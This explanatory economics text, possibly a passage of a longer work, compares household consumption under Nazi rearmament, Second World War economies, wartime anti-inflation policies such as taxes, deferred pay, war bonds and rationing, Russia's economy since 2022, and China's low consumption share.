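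- **Consumer industries.** Firms needed permission to buy certain materials or invest in new plant, which held back textiles in particular.
- **Compulsory investment.** In 1934 the government made lignite-mining companies finance a new firm, Brabag, to produce petrol from coal.
- **Prices.** Controls kept many prices below the level at which supply would have met demand, so people queued or used the black market.

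In *Deficit spending in the Nazi recovery, 1933–1938*, Ritschl (2002) concludes that the Nazi regime deliberately crowded out private demand to make room for rearmament. The regime already spent more on the military than on civilian job creation in 1934, when millions of people were still out of work.

### Guns, butter and margarine

The American economist Burton Klein, who had studied the German war economy for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, argued in 1959 that pre-war Germany had produced both "butter" and "guns" rather than rearming at consumers' expense. He found that civilian consumption had equalled or passed its previous peak by 1937. He argued that the unemployed could be put to work making both civilian and military goods until 1936, and that when labour ran short in 1937 and 1938 the government was unwilling to ask for sacrifices. The historian Werner Abelshauser later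 came to a similar view. The historian Christoph Buchheim called the recovery "distorted growth".

Spoerer and Streb point out that much of this disagreement comes from the choice of starting year. Abelshauser compared the late 1930s with 1932, the bottom of the Depression, while Buchheim compared them with the boom of the late 1920s. Time's *GERMANY*, a magazine report from the period, made both comparisons. It put German consumption above its 1932 level, but it put immediate consumption, which excluded spending on housing construction, 10 per cent below its 1927 level. Klein was right that the government avoided an outright cut. But output had grown a great deal over the decade, so the return of consumption to near its old level is weak evidence that the government was protecting it.

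The food people ate had also changed. Spoerer and Streb compare average diets in the late 1920s, in the late 1930s and in West Germany in 1951, when real income per head was about the same as in 1937–38 but the state controlled food much less:

| Per person, 1927–28 = 100 | 1937–38 | 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Real disposable income | 112 | 113 |
| Wheat flour products | 90 | 108 |
| Rye flour products | 105 | 65 |
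| Fresh fruit | 98 | 145 |
| Tropical fruit | 77 | 128 |
| Margarine | 85 | 139 |
| Butter | 122 | 76 |
| Meat | 106 | 73 |

Germans in 1951 had similar incomes to those of 1937–38 but faced fewer controls, and they ate more white bread, fruit and margarine and much less rye. The meat figures fit the argument less well, because people ate more meat in 1937–38 than in either of the other periods. Spoerer and Streb suggest that farmers in 1951 had probably not yet replaced all the cattle lost in the war. If so, 1951 is an imperfect guide to what people would have chosen in 1937.

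They have a better argument that does not depend on 1951. A typical worker's household spent 863 Reichsmarks on food in 1927–28, and the average diet of 1935–36 would have cost 859 at the same prices. A family in 1927–28 could therefore have bought the later diet for slightly less, but chose a different one. If tastes stayed the same, people in 1935–36 were eating food they liked less on almost the same real income. The 1937–38 diet would have cost 884 Reichsmarks at 1927–28 prices, more than families had spent in 1927–28, so this comparison cannot show whether people were better or worse off by then.

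Winkler (2015), in *Feast or Famine*, used the budgets of 4,376 households surveyed in 1927 and 1937 to estimate how much households lost when food price controls made them buy substitutes. The average working-class household lost the equivalent of 7 per cent of its disposable income.

The evidence on health is more mixed than Baten and Wagner's phrase "mortality and nutritional crisis" suggests. Between 1932 and 1937 the German death rate rose from 10.8 to 11.7 per 1,000 people, while the average for 20 European countries fell. Deaths among children aged 5 to 15 rose by almost 14 per cent, and diphtheria cases doubled. But infant mortality fell by 19 per cent, and in every other age group the death rate changed by less than 4 per cent. Diphtheria had also been spreading since the mid-1920s, before the Nazis came to power.

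The average height of schoolchildren in Stuttgart and Leipzig rose quickly in the 1920s but barely rose or even fell in the 1930s, while children in Leeds and Glasgow kept getting taller. Two cities may not represent the whole country, but the heights and the children's death rates both suggest a shortage of protein. Overwork in arms factories seems an unlikely cause, because adults of working age were not dying at much higher rates. The state could have afforded to spend more on public health, which in 1937 received about 0.4 per cent as much money as arms.

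### Six economies at war

Britain and the United States began the war with far smaller arms programmes than Germany but caught up quickly. The table uses estimates of output and military spending that Harrison collected. The last column is a rough calculation, based on those estimates, of the output left for everything except the military.

| | GDP per head, 1938 (1990 dollars) | Peak military share of output | Largest rise in two years (percentage points) | Output in the peak year (1939 = 100) | Output left for civilian uses (1939 = 100) |
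|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,134 | 45% (1944) | 32 | 172 | 96 |
| Britain | 5,983 | 55% (1943) | 38 | 126 | 67 |
| Germany | 5,126 | 70% (1943) | 29 | 111 | 43 |
| Italy | 3,244 | 23% (1941) | 15 | 95 | 80 |
| Japan | 2,356 | 76% (1944) | 43 | 103 | 32 |
| Soviet Union (1940 = 100) | 2,150 | 61% (1942) | 44 | 66 | 31 |

The last column includes civilian investment and leaves out net imports, so it does not measure household consumption. Households usually lost less than the column's figures because governments cut investment heavily. American household consumption kept rising even though total civilian output fell slightly.

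The gap was especially large in the Soviet Union. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, estimates that household consumption per worker fell to its lowest point in 1943, at about three-fifths of its 1940 level, and recovered to four-fifths in 1944. Total civilian output had fallen by about two-thirds. The country limited the fall in consumption by not replacing worn-out buildings and equipment, and by 1943 it was receiving more foreign aid. Fewer people also had to live on what remained, because the German army had occupied territory where more than 60 million Soviet citizens had lived before the war.

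Soldiers complicate the comparison further, because the military budget pays for their food and boots, which no longer count as household consumption. The historian Richard Overy inferred from the military's high share of German output that German civilians had lost more than earlier writers thought. Harrison replied that this does not necessarily follow, because the military share included the upkeep of more than nine million men whom their families no longer had to feed. But Overy has a strong case against the old belief that Hitler protected consumers until late in the war. The military already took 52 per cent of German output in 1941, about the same as in Britain. Harrison concludes that any remaining slack in the German economy was in wasteful arms factories, not in household consumption.

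The Soviet defence share also depends on which prices are used. Mass production cut the price of Soviet weapons by about 40 per cent between 1940 and 1943, while food prices at the peasant markets rose tenfold. A secret wartime calculation put defence at 38 per cent of the Soviet net product in 1942 at current prices and 57 per cent at pre-war prices. The 57 per cent figure is the better guide to how far production had moved from civilian goods to arms, because the 38 per cent figure also reflects how expensive food had become.

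### How fast governments moved output

Governments could redirect resources much faster in war than in peacetime. Germany took six years to raise its military share from 3 to 23 per cent, then one year to raise it to 40 per cent. Britain's share rose from 15 per cent in 1939 to 44 per cent in 1940. The Soviet share rose from 28 to 61 per cent between 1941 and 1942, and Japan's from 43 to 76 per cent between 1943 and 1944. In peacetime, Soviet industrialisation had taken nine years to move nearly 30 per cent of GNP out of private consumption.

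These jumps did not always last. Japan's last-minute effort ended in economic collapse. Harrison thinks the Soviet Union could not have kept up its 1942 effort for more than a year, but rising output and foreign aid eased the strain in 1943. Central control does not explain the speed of mobilisation very well. Japan had a highly centralised war economy and mobilised late, while the Soviet Union mobilised fastest when its administration was in chaos.

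### Idle workers and factories

Civilians do not have to receive less when the military's share of output rises, as long as output grows fast enough. The United States came close to this because so much of its economy had been idle. Unemployment fell from 14.6 per cent in 1940 to 1.2 per cent in 1944, according to Tassava's overview of the American war economy. Civilian employment rose by 6.4 million over those years, even though more than 11 million Americans were in uniform by the end. Women, young people and others who had not been looking for work helped fill the jobs.

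Harrison calculated how much of the increase in war spending each country could cover from growth:

- In the United States, growth covered about two-thirds of the increase that the country paid for itself.
- In Britain, it covered just over half.
- In Germany, it covered at most a third of the increase in military spending after 1939.
- In the Soviet Union, it covered nothing at first, because output fell steeply between 1940 and 1942.

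Germany had also benefited from idle capacity, but earlier. Between 1932 and 1938 its GNP grew by almost three times as much as its military spending, so Hitler could rearm without cutting consumption outright. When the war began, Germany had already used up most of its spare labour. The Soviet economy was short of workers even before the war, so any extra rearmament had to take resources from civilian uses, above all household consumption.

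### What richer countries could spare

A rich country can also take more from households before people go hungry. Suppose bare subsistence costs 1,000 dollars a year per person at the table's prices. In 1938 the United States produced 5,134 dollars per head above that level, or 84 per cent of its output, and the Soviet Union produced 1,150 dollars above it, or 53 per cent. The Soviet Union therefore had much less to spare when it tried to devote 61 per cent of its output to the war, and by then its output had fallen by a third.

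Poor countries also need a larger share of their workers to grow food. Around 1940, farming employed 57 per cent of Soviet workers, compared with 26 per cent in Germany, 17 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in Britain. The average Soviet farm worker produced a third as much as the average worker in the rest of the economy. Millions of people had to keep farming to feed soldiers and arms workers.

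A high income made it easier to spare resources for war, but a government still had to be able to collect them and get them to the right factories. Italy was richer than the Soviet Union but never devoted even a quarter of its output to the war. Like Japan, it depended on imported fuel and materials, and the Allied blockade cut off much of the supply. Britain also depended on imports, but the Allies controlled the sea routes. The Soviet Union was nearly self-sufficient, and its procurement system stopped farmers from withholding food from the towns.

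### Burdens moved abroad

Germany passed part of the cost of the war to the people it conquered. By 1942–43 its net imports were worth about a sixth of its national income. Counting these imports raises Germany's civilian figure for 1943 from 43 to roughly 64 per cent of the 1939 level.

Harrison reports that Germany extracted 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway. French output in 1943 was about two-fifths below its 1938 level. If the occupiers took 35 per cent of it, the French had less than two-fifths of their pre-war output left for all purposes. Germany took much less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe, although Nazi leaders had expected those conquests to feed the Reich. By 1944 it was also using the labour of 7.5 million prisoners of war and foreign workers, many of whom it had brought by force.

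The historian Götz Aly argued that this plunder, together with property stolen from Jews, paid for a wartime welfare state that bought the loyalty of ordinary Germans. Tooze, one of Aly's critics, notes that this claim depends on the regime having asked little of its own people. That is hard to accept when military spending was 70 per cent of output. Plunder left Germans with more than they would otherwise have had, but their households still bore part of the cost of the war.

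Under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid, the United States sent goods worth 13.8 billion dollars to Britain and 9.5 billion to the Soviet Union. Foreign supplies were worth about a tenth of output in each country in 1943. If the Soviet Union used all of its supplies for the war effort, they reduced the burden on its own production that year from 61 to 51 per cent of GDP. This aid cost the United States, the country best able to spare it, at most about 6 per cent of its national income.

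### Did American consumption really rise?

Higgs argues that the official figures exaggerate American wartime consumption. Statisticians adjusted spending for inflation using a price index based on legal prices, which the government controlled. A shop that could not charge more for a shirt could sell a thinner one at the same price, and some goods were available only illegally, at a higher price. If true prices rose faster than the index, real consumption rose more slowly than reported, or fell.

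Estimates of household consumption are sensitive to errors in the price index. If spending per head rises by 50 per cent and the index shows prices rising by 25 per cent, consumption per head appears to rise by 20 per cent. If prices actually rose by 50 per cent, people consumed no more than before.

The price record roughly fits Higgs's argument. Tassava reports inflation of 3.5 per cent a year from April 1942 to June 1946, when controls were strictest, and an annual rate of 28 per cent over the next six months. But this jump cannot measure how much inflation the controls had hidden, because people came out of the war with savings they had been unable to spend. Spending those savings could have pushed up prices even if the wartime index had been accurate.

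One reply to Higgs is that millions of families gained a wage. A household whose main earner had been unemployed in 1940 could buy more in 1944 even if prices had risen more than the index did. Tassava thinks many American civilians enjoyed a stable or better standard of living, though conditions stagnated or worsened in parts of the rural South. This reply is strongest when the comparison starts in the Depression. A comparison with 1941 favours Higgs more, because unemployment had already fallen below 10 per cent by then.

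Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union also had price controls and poorer goods, so correcting for hidden inflation would reduce their consumption figures too. American households would probably still have fared best, but it is uncertain whether they consumed more than before the war or about the same. Some of what they lost is almost impossible to value. For example, American carmakers switched fully to war production in 1942, and a price index can't record the price of new cars when people can't buy them.

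## How did wartime governments keep people from spending their wages?

When a car factory switches to tanks, its workers still earn wages but no longer make anything households can buy. Suppose households have 100 to spend after tax, while the consumer goods on sale are worth 70 at current prices. Economists call the extra 30 an inflationary gap. If people try to spend all their money, prices rise until the same goods cost 100, an increase of about 43 per cent. To prevent this, the government has to tax the 30, get people to save it, or stop them from spending it.

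None of these methods produces more goods. Keynes (1940), in *How to Pay for the War*, compared civilian consumption to a cake of fixed size. One worker who earns more can buy a larger slice, but only by leaving less for others. The methods differ in how they divide the cake and in what people own after the war:

| What happens to the 30 | Goods households get now | What they keep for later |
|---|---|---|
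| Higher taxes | 70 | Nothing |
| Deferred pay or war bonds | 70 | A claim on 30, plus interest |
| Higher prices | 70 | Nothing, unless they own the firms that profit |
| Price control alone | 70, after queuing | 30 in cash or bank deposits |

### Letting prices rise

Keynes used round figures for Britain to show how inflation can pay for a war. Households have £4,600 million after tax, but only £3,250 million of goods are available. If they save £700 million and try to spend the other £3,900 million, prices rise by 20 per cent. The extra £650 million they spend goes to the owners of the goods. The government takes more than half of it in tax and borrows much of the rest.

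Workers then ask for higher wages, and employers have little reason to refuse, since they would lose most of the extra profit in tax. But higher wages don't create more goods, so prices stay 20 per cent ahead of wages and other costs. Prices are 32 per cent above their starting level once costs have risen by 10 per cent, and 68 per cent above it once costs have risen by 40 per cent. The method works only while wages lag behind prices, and people on fixed pensions never catch up.

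Governments remembered the inflation of the First World War, when the American cost of living rose by 50 per cent between 1914 and 1918. The official index that Kuznets reproduces shows a rise of 24 per cent between 1939 and 1943.

### Taxing ordinary wages

Keynes calculated that making the rich pay, as many people in Britain wanted, would not raise enough money. Taking all income above £500 a year would bring in £625 million, only two-thirds of what the state still needed. People earning £5 a week or less made up 88 per cent of the population and did about two-thirds of the consuming, so any workable plan had to reduce their spending power.

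Britain raised the basic rate of income tax from 28 per cent before the war to 50 per cent in 1941, according to Financial World's *Paying the price for war* (2014). British official figures on ibiblio, an online archive, show taxes rising from 21 per cent of personal income in 1938 to 30 per cent in 1944. These percentages include taxes on goods, and part of the increase came because people spent more on heavily taxed beer, tobacco and entertainment.

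The United States had 4 million federal taxpayers in 1939 and 43 million in 1945. Employers began deducting the tax from each paycheck, so workers could not spend it. But according to Tassava, taxes covered only $136.8 billion of the war's $304 billion total cost.

### Keynes's deferred pay

Keynes objected that a tax on wages would make people work harder for the war and never receive anything for it. He proposed taking part of their pay and returning it later. A married man with two young children who earned 80 shillings (£4) a week would have 12¼ shillings paid into a blocked account at 2½ per cent interest. He would also receive a new family allowance of 10 shillings, leaving him 77¾ shillings to spend.

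Keynes expected total consumption to stay about the same among people earning up to £5 a week and to fall by about a third among those earning more. The government would release the savings in the first slump after the war, when spending them would help put idle workers and factories back to use. A tax on wealth would cover the repayments.

Britain adopted a much smaller version of Keynes's plan in its 1941 budget. Time's *Great Britain War Hurts* reported that the budget added about two million low earners to the tax rolls and promised to credit the extra tax to them after the war. About 10.5 million taxpayers earned these "post-war credits" in the first year, according to Hansard (1943), the British parliamentary record. Hansard (1978) puts the total at £765 million over five years, whereas Keynes had aimed for £600 million a year.

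The government was also slow to repay the credits, and did not let everyone claim without restriction until 1973. At the end of 1971 it still owed £137 million before interest. Hansard (1972) records that this sum would buy only as much as about £45 million had bought when the credits began. People who were repaid earlier lost less, but for those repaid last, deferred pay had become mostly a tax.

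### War bonds

Some American officials wanted compulsory saving too. President Roosevelt and his Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, insisted on voluntary bonds, partly because they thought the sales campaigns would build support for the war (Brunet, Hilt and Jaremski, 2023, *Inflation, War Bonds, and the Rise of Republicans in the 1950s*). The main bond for households, series E, paid 2.9 per cent a year if the owner kept it to maturity. Owners could cash it in early for a lower return but could not sell it to anyone else.

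American personal saving jumped from 5.2 per cent of GDP in 1940 to 19.2 per cent in 1942. War bonds do not account for all of this increase, because someone who moves 100 dollars from a bank account into a bond spends no less than before. *Assessing the Effects of the WWII Bond Drives on Household Savings* (Brunet, Hilt and Jaremski, 2024) compares counties to see how much of the saving was new. Richer counties may have had more money for both bonds and bank deposits, so the paper uses participation in First World War bond drives to isolate the effect of local campaigning.

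Economists found that every $100 of series E bonds reduced the flow into bank accounts by $65, leaving about $35 of new saving. New saving was about $65 per $100 of bonds in counties with a lot of manufacturing and close to zero elsewhere. Large manufacturers commonly offered to deduct bond payments from wages, so these deductions probably did more to reduce spending than the parades and film stars used to promote the bonds, but the economists could not see who had signed up for deductions.

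People also saved because there were no new cars or refrigerators to buy. Brunet (2021), in *War, Pandemic, and Household Saving*, attributes about 60 per cent of the unusual wartime saving to the combined effect of incentives to save, government spending that raised incomes, and limits on consumption.

British households' above-normal saving during the war totalled about 90 per cent of one year's disposable income, compared with about 71 per cent in the United States. The British government had closed off most other uses for the money. Firms needed licences to buy materials, banks could lend only for war work, and exchange controls kept money in the country. The state could therefore borrow at 3 per cent, even though its deficit in 1941 was more than 40 per cent of national income.

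Germany borrowed from households through savings banks rather than through a public bond campaign, which could have failed for lack of support. Workers who could find little to buy deposited their wages, and the banks used the deposits to buy government debt. Savers saw their balances grow and did not have to decide whether to finance the war.

### Why price control needs rationing

A price limit alone leads to queues, as low official prices did in Soviet shops. If goods worth 70 are on sale and customers bring 100, the shops sell out early. Customers still have 30 to spend, so a butcher can sell meat under the counter for more than the legal price. Keynes expected shortages to come before runaway inflation, because shopkeepers in 1940 were reluctant to be seen raising prices.

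Rationing gives each person a share, so arriving early at the shops no longer helps. But people can spend the leftover money on other goods. Suppose households have 100 to spend on goods worth 70 at current prices, and half of those goods are rationed at fixed prices. Households spend 35 on the rationed goods and have 65 left for the other 35 worth of goods. If they spend it all and those prices are not controlled, the prices rise by 86 per cent. Britain did not ration bread, fruit or vegetables during the war (Cartwright, *Rationing in Wartime Britain*), so it could not rely on ration books alone.

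Keynes also disliked identical rations because people want different things. Britain partly solved this with points rationing, which it introduced for tinned foods in late 1941. Everyone received the same number of points to spend on any food in the scheme, and each food had a price in points as well as in money. If salmon cost 20 points a tin and beans cost 5, someone with 20 points could buy one tin of salmon or four of beans. When salmon ran short, officials raised its price in points, which reduced demand without letting rich people outbid poor ones.

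American inflation fell from an annual rate of 10.3 per cent in the six months before strict controls to 3.5 per cent under them. In Britain, subsidies that grew from £36 million in 1938 to £249 million in 1945 helped hold the rise in the official cost-of-living index to about 30 per cent during the war. The German index rose by only about 12 per cent between 1939 and 1944, but it relied on legal prices, like the American index that Higgs criticised, so it is a poor measure of how well the government had dealt with the gap.

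### What happened to the savings

After controls ended in 1946, some American households spent their wartime savings, but households as a whole kept saving, contrary to the common account. Their saving rate fell to 9.5 per cent in 1946 and 4.3 per cent in 1947, close to its pre-war norm, according to FEE, an American free-market foundation. Much of the postwar boom therefore came from people spending more of their current income. Wartime savings also went into housing. Brunet's *After the War* finds a strong association between wartime saving and growth in the housing stock in the late 1940s.

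Savers who kept their war bonds lost purchasing power to inflation. A series E bond bought in 1942 paid back a third more dollars after ten years, but consumer prices had risen by about 60 per cent. Brunet and colleagues find that in the elections of 1952 and 1956, counties that had bought more war bonds swung further towards the Republicans, who campaigned against inflation.

British bondholders lost more, but more slowly. Public debt fell from 230 per cent of national income in 1946 to 34 per cent in 1991, mainly because inflation averaged 7 per cent a year. Financial World points out that many of these bondholders were factory workers and other people on low incomes.

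German savers lost most of their money at once in June 1948, when the western occupation authorities replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark. Wages carried over one for one, but savers eventually received only about 6.50 new marks for every 100 old ones, apart from a small allowance per person. Owners of houses, factories and hoarded goods kept them. Traders who had been holding back stock began filling their shop windows almost overnight, because the new money was worth having.

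In the Soviet currency reform of December 1947, cash lost nine-tenths of its value, and most state bonds, which officials had pressed workers to buy, lost two-thirds. Savings-bank deposits of up to 3,000 roubles kept their full value. The reform was therefore hardest on people who kept their money at home, including peasants who had sold food at very high wartime prices.

### Russia since 2022

Russia has fought a large war in Ukraine since February 2022 without general rationing. Its 2026 budget planned about 13 trillion roubles for national defence, or between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP. That is about a tenth of the share the Soviet Union spent on its military in 1942, so Russia today is only partly a war economy.

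Households gained at first because the army and the arms factories competed for scarce workers, and pay rose faster than prices. Real disposable income, meaning income after tax and inflation, grew by more than 5 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. It grew by another 7.4 per cent in 2025, according to Kolinichenko (2026), in *Росстат*.

Russia's central bank tried to restrain spending by making saving attractive. It raised its main interest rate to 21 per cent in October 2024 and had lowered it to 16 per cent by the end of 2025. This is nearly the opposite of British policy in the 1940s, when savers accepted 3 per cent because they had few other choices. High rates also put much of the burden on businesses and families that need to borrow. According to *More Rubles, Less Buying Power* (Trickett, 2026), they were still moving money towards the banks in November 2026. The government has also turned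 to taxes, raising value-added tax from 20 to 22 per cent in January 2026.

The squeeze on Russian households began to show in 2026, but so far their gains have slowed with no measured fall. Real disposable income grew by 3 per cent in the first nine months. Interfax's *Реальные располагаемые доходы населения РФ в III квартале выросли на 3,4%* (2026) reports that growth rose from 2.6 per cent in the first quarter to 3.4 per cent in the third. Kommersant's *Частный спрос продолжает слабеть* (2026) cites an estimate by Alfa-Bank, a large private bank, that real consumer spending in September was 2.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, with demand for non-food goods slowing.

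Investment has suffered much more, falling by 8.5 per cent in the first nine months. GDP grew by only 1 per cent in the third quarter, and consumer demand drove the growth, according to Vedomosti's *Росстат оценил рост ВВП в III квартале в 1%* (2026). If consumption is growing faster than output, its share of GDP is probably rising. Russia seems to be protecting households while letting investment in new buildings and equipment fall, as several governments did in the Second World War.

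Trickett doubts that Russians are doing as well as the official figures suggest. Demand for New Year holidays has fallen by 13 per cent, and people think prices are rising by about 15 per cent a year, while official inflation is 6 to 7 per cent. Average pay in August was 10.7 per cent higher than a year earlier. At the official inflation rate, it bought about 4 per cent more, but if prices had risen by 15 per cent, it bought about 4 per cent less. People tend to overestimate inflation in peaceful countries too, so the official figure is probably closer to the truth. Households may come under more strain in 2027, when Trickett expects budget cuts to reach them.

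## Why do Chinese households consume so small a share of what China produces?

Chinese households consume a smaller share of output than Soviet households did in 1980, even though China is at peace and its shops are full. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that household consumption was 40.1 per cent of China's GDP in 2025 (Zhou and Jiang 2026, *Global entities hail nation's consumption-led growth*). Ofer put the Soviet share at about 50 per cent, and the median for OECD countries today is well above that.

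China's income per head is still well below that of rich countries, so countries with incomes closer to China's are a fairer comparison. On World Bank figures, households consume about 60 per cent of GDP in Malaysia and Turkey and more than that in Brazil and Mexico. Even in Japan and South Korea, which also grew by investing heavily, the share never fell far below 50 per cent.

### The share since 1952

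| China, % of GDP | Household consumption | Total consumption, including government |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 65 | 79 |
| 1978 | 49 | 62 |
| 2000 | 47 | 63 |
| 2010 | 35 | 49 |
| 2025 | 40 | 57 |

The figures up to 2010 are official, and later revisions have changed some of them by about a percentage point. Total consumption for 2025 is GDP minus investment (38.8 per cent) and the trade surplus (about 4 per cent), as given in the IMF's yearly review of the economy, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Chinese officials usually quote total consumption, which includes government spending on teachers, doctors, soldiers and administrators. China looks much closer to other countries on this measure than on household consumption.

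Under Mao Zedong, China copied much of the Soviet method. The state gave priority to heavy industry, made itself the only legal buyer of grain in 1953 and merged peasants' farms into collectives. In 1958 it launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to catch up with the industrial countries within a few years. Accumulation reached nearly 44 per cent of national income in 1959. Local officials greatly exaggerated the harvest, and the state took about 40 per cent of the grain actually grown, compared with a quarter in 1957. It sold some of this grain back to the villages but exported about 4 million tonnes. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959–61 run from about 15 million to more than 40 million. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that more people died in regions that grew more grain per head, which they attribute to a procurement system that could not adjust when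 harvests fell. Official figures show consumption per head growing by about 2 per cent a year between 1952 and 1978, but people ate no more grain in 1978 than in 1957.

Families regained control of their fields after 1978, incomes rose, and the consumption share stayed near half of GDP for two decades. Most of the later fall came between 2000 and 2010, when the share shrank by about a quarter. Households were still getting richer very quickly. Output per head grew about two and a half times over the decade, so consumption per head nearly doubled. The Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, puts the growth of real consumer spending at 9 per cent a year, enough to double it about every eight years, compared with 2 per cent in the United States.

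### A small income or a large saving rate?

Households can consume a small share of output because they receive a small share of it as income, or because they save a lot of what they receive:

consumption share = household share of income × (1 − saving rate)

The Asia Society puts Chinese household income at 61 per cent of GDP and thinks genuine rebalancing would raise it to nearly 70. If households receive 61 per cent of GDP and consume 40 per cent of GDP, they save about a third of their income. This fits 国家统计局's *2026年前三季度居民收入和消费支出情况* (2026), the household survey of China's National Bureau of Statistics. In the first nine months of 2026 the average person had 34,230 yuan of disposable income and spent 22,354, leaving 35 per cent unspent.

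The table shows what the consumption share would be if households received more, saved less, or both. A saving rate of 15 per cent would still be high in many rich countries.

| | Households save 34% | Households save 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Household income is 61% of GDP | 40 | 52 |
| Household income is 70% of GDP | 46 | 60 |

High household saving explains roughly two-thirds of the gap between consuming 40 per cent of output and consuming 60 per cent, and low household income explains the rest. The two causes are hard to separate, because low returns on savings reduce households' income and may also force them to save more.

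### How income goes to producers

The economists Michael Pettis and Nicholas Lardy attribute low consumption mainly to policies that transfer income from households to producers. In Pettis's account, wages grew more slowly than productivity, a cheap currency made imports more expensive for consumers, and low interest rates let firms borrow cheaply at depositors' expense.

Until 2015 the government capped the interest banks could pay on deposits, where households held most of their financial wealth. The banks lent much of this money to state firms, property developers and local governments. Lardy estimated in 2008 that the cap cost households about 4 per cent of GDP. If they had received that money and spent two-thirds of it, household consumption's share of GDP would have been less than 3 percentage points higher.

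Low rates can also make people save more. Someone who wants 200,000 yuan for old age in 20 years has to put aside about 6,700 yuan a year if deposits earn 4 per cent, but about 9,100 if they earn 1 per cent. Other people save less when returns are low, so the overall effect is uncertain.

The Asia Society considers higher deposit rates the most powerful remedy. It argues that households earn too little from their assets, and that wages are no longer the main problem because they make up the same share of GDP in China as in the United States. Income from assets made up only 7.8 per cent of disposable income in the 2026 survey. The IMF recommends nearly the opposite, further monetary easing to revive demand. The Asia Society's case was stronger when Lardy made his estimate. By 2025 ten-year government bonds yielded only 1.8 per cent, so banks could not pay savers much more without losing money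 or charging borrowers more in a weak economy.

State firms also keep income away from households. They pay ordinary profits tax, but between 1994 and 2007 they paid no dividends to the government. They have paid some since, though much of the money has gone back to state firms. National saving was 42.1 per cent of GDP in 2025, and household saving, on the figures above, was about 21 per cent of GDP, so firms and the government did about half of the country's saving. Not all of that half was saved by state firms. Higher dividends would raise household consumption only if the government passed them on as pensions, services or tax cuts.

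Local governments have had strong reasons to spend on factories and roads instead of pensions, because officials' promotions have depended partly on local growth and new factories bring in taxes, while larger pensions only add to spending. *IMF urges China to make more forceful efforts to boost domestic demand* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that support for chosen industries costs about 4 per cent of Chinese GDP, compared with 1.5 per cent in the European Union. The IMF recommends halving this support. If the 2 per cent of GDP this freed went to households, and they saved their usual share of it, household consumption as a share of GDP would rise by 1.3 percentage points.

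The IMF also judges China's currency to be 12 to 21 per cent undervalued, after adjusting for prices and trade. An undervalued currency helps exporters and makes foreign goods more expensive for households, but the IMF's figure can't be converted directly into percentage points of consumption's share of GDP.

### Why households save a third of their income

China's government spends about 3.5 per cent of GDP on healthcare and 3.1 per cent on social security. OECD governments average 7.2 and 8.2 per cent, and emerging-economy governments 5.0 and 6.1 per cent, according to *Reforms to Reduce China's High Household Savings* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A family that would have to pay for an operation itself has good reason to save.

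To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues compared about 240 Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province, between 2012 and 2022. Where spending on social security rose by 10 per cent, rural households' saving rate later fell by 0.5 percentage points. A 10 per cent rise in healthcare spending was associated with a fall of 0.8 points. Urban households' saving hardly changed, probably because they already had better cover.

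The household registration system, or hukou, also holds down consumption. Since 1958 it has classed every citizen as urban or rural. Over 200 million people with a rural registration live in cities, where it limits their access to schools, pensions and healthcare. Xu and colleagues found that urban households without an urban hukou saved 6.8 percentage points more of their income than similar households with one.

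The effect on the whole economy is smaller than this gap suggests. These migrants are about 18 per cent of the population. If they earn average incomes, saving 6.8 points less would raise national consumption by about 0.7 per cent of GDP. *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (Garcia-Macia, 2026) gives the IMF's own estimate as 0.6 points. Even that figure may be too high, because some migrants save to go home and build a house, and a new registration might not change their plans.

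Families also save for flats and old age. From around 1980 to 2015 the government limited most urban couples to one child. Parents who would once have relied on several children had to provide more for themselves, and they had fewer children to spend money on. The economists Taha Choukhmane, Nicolas Coeurdacier and Keyu Jin attribute at least 30 per cent of the rise in household saving to this policy. As a check, they looked at parents of twins, who had two children despite the limit, and found that they saved less.

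Because many parents preferred sons, China also ended up with more young men than young women. Shang-Jin Wei and Xiaobo Zhang argued that parents of sons saved hard to buy a flat that would attract a bride, and that this competition could explain about half of the rise in saving between 1990 and 2007. The estimates for different causes can't simply be added up, because a family saving for a son's flat may also be saving for old age.

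House prices have fallen since 2021. Xu and colleagues find that people without a home have stopped saving extra for a deposit, probably because many have postponed buying. But homeowners save more when their homes are worth less compared with their income, and most Chinese families own a home.

### Transfers or choice?

The IMF's selected-issues paper *People's Republic of China* (2017) attributed high household saving mainly to the one-child policy and to the loss of the old safety net, when state firms stopped providing pensions and clinics for life. It forecast that saving would fall as the population aged, but in early 2026 the household saving rate was still above its pre-pandemic level. The property slump may be hiding the effect of ageing, but demography alone does not explain recent household saving well.

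Pettis and Lardy's explanation works best for the 2000s, when the share fell fastest and interest rates were furthest below free-market levels. It explains less well why households still save a third of their income today. The estimated effects of social spending and hukou come to about 3 points of GDP, which is too little to account for the remainder. Habit may explain some of it, because people whose incomes double every eight years can be slow to raise their spending to match.

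The state created the one-child policy, the hukou system and the thin safety net that push households to save, so this saving is not simply a free choice. In the 1930s the Soviet state took what it needed through taxes and procurement, whereas Chinese households save a third of their income, largely through banks and property, and own assets in return. How much they have given up depends on what those assets are worth when they want to spend the money.

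### How much consumption do the statistics miss?

Some economists think Chinese households consume much more than the official figures show. The value of living in one's own home counts as consumption, but China long estimated it from construction costs, which gave figures far below market rents in cities like Shanghai. Business owners can also buy cars and dinners through their firms, and rich families often refuse surveys or understate their spending. Jun Zhang and Tian Zhu argued that correcting for all three would raise consumption's share of GDP by about 10 percentage points.

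How much correcting an undercount of household consumption raises its share of GDP depends on the cause. If a family car appears in the accounts as a firm's investment, moving it to household consumption raises the consumption share by the car's full value. But if statisticians have missed some housing services, adding them raises GDP as well as consumption, so the share rises by less. Adding services worth 5 per cent of GDP would raise the share only from 40 to 43 per cent. The missing services would have to be worth a fifth of GDP for the share to reach 50 per cent.

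In December 2024 the statistics bureau raised its figure for 2023 GDP by 2.7 per cent, partly because it had started using market rents for urban homes. Even if the whole revision had been household consumption, it would have added only about 1.6 points to consumption's share of GDP. Zhang and Zhu's correction applied to the older figures, so the latest ones already include part of it. Adding all 10 points of their correction to the latest figure would bring China's share to about 50 per cent, still below Malaysia's or Turkey's.

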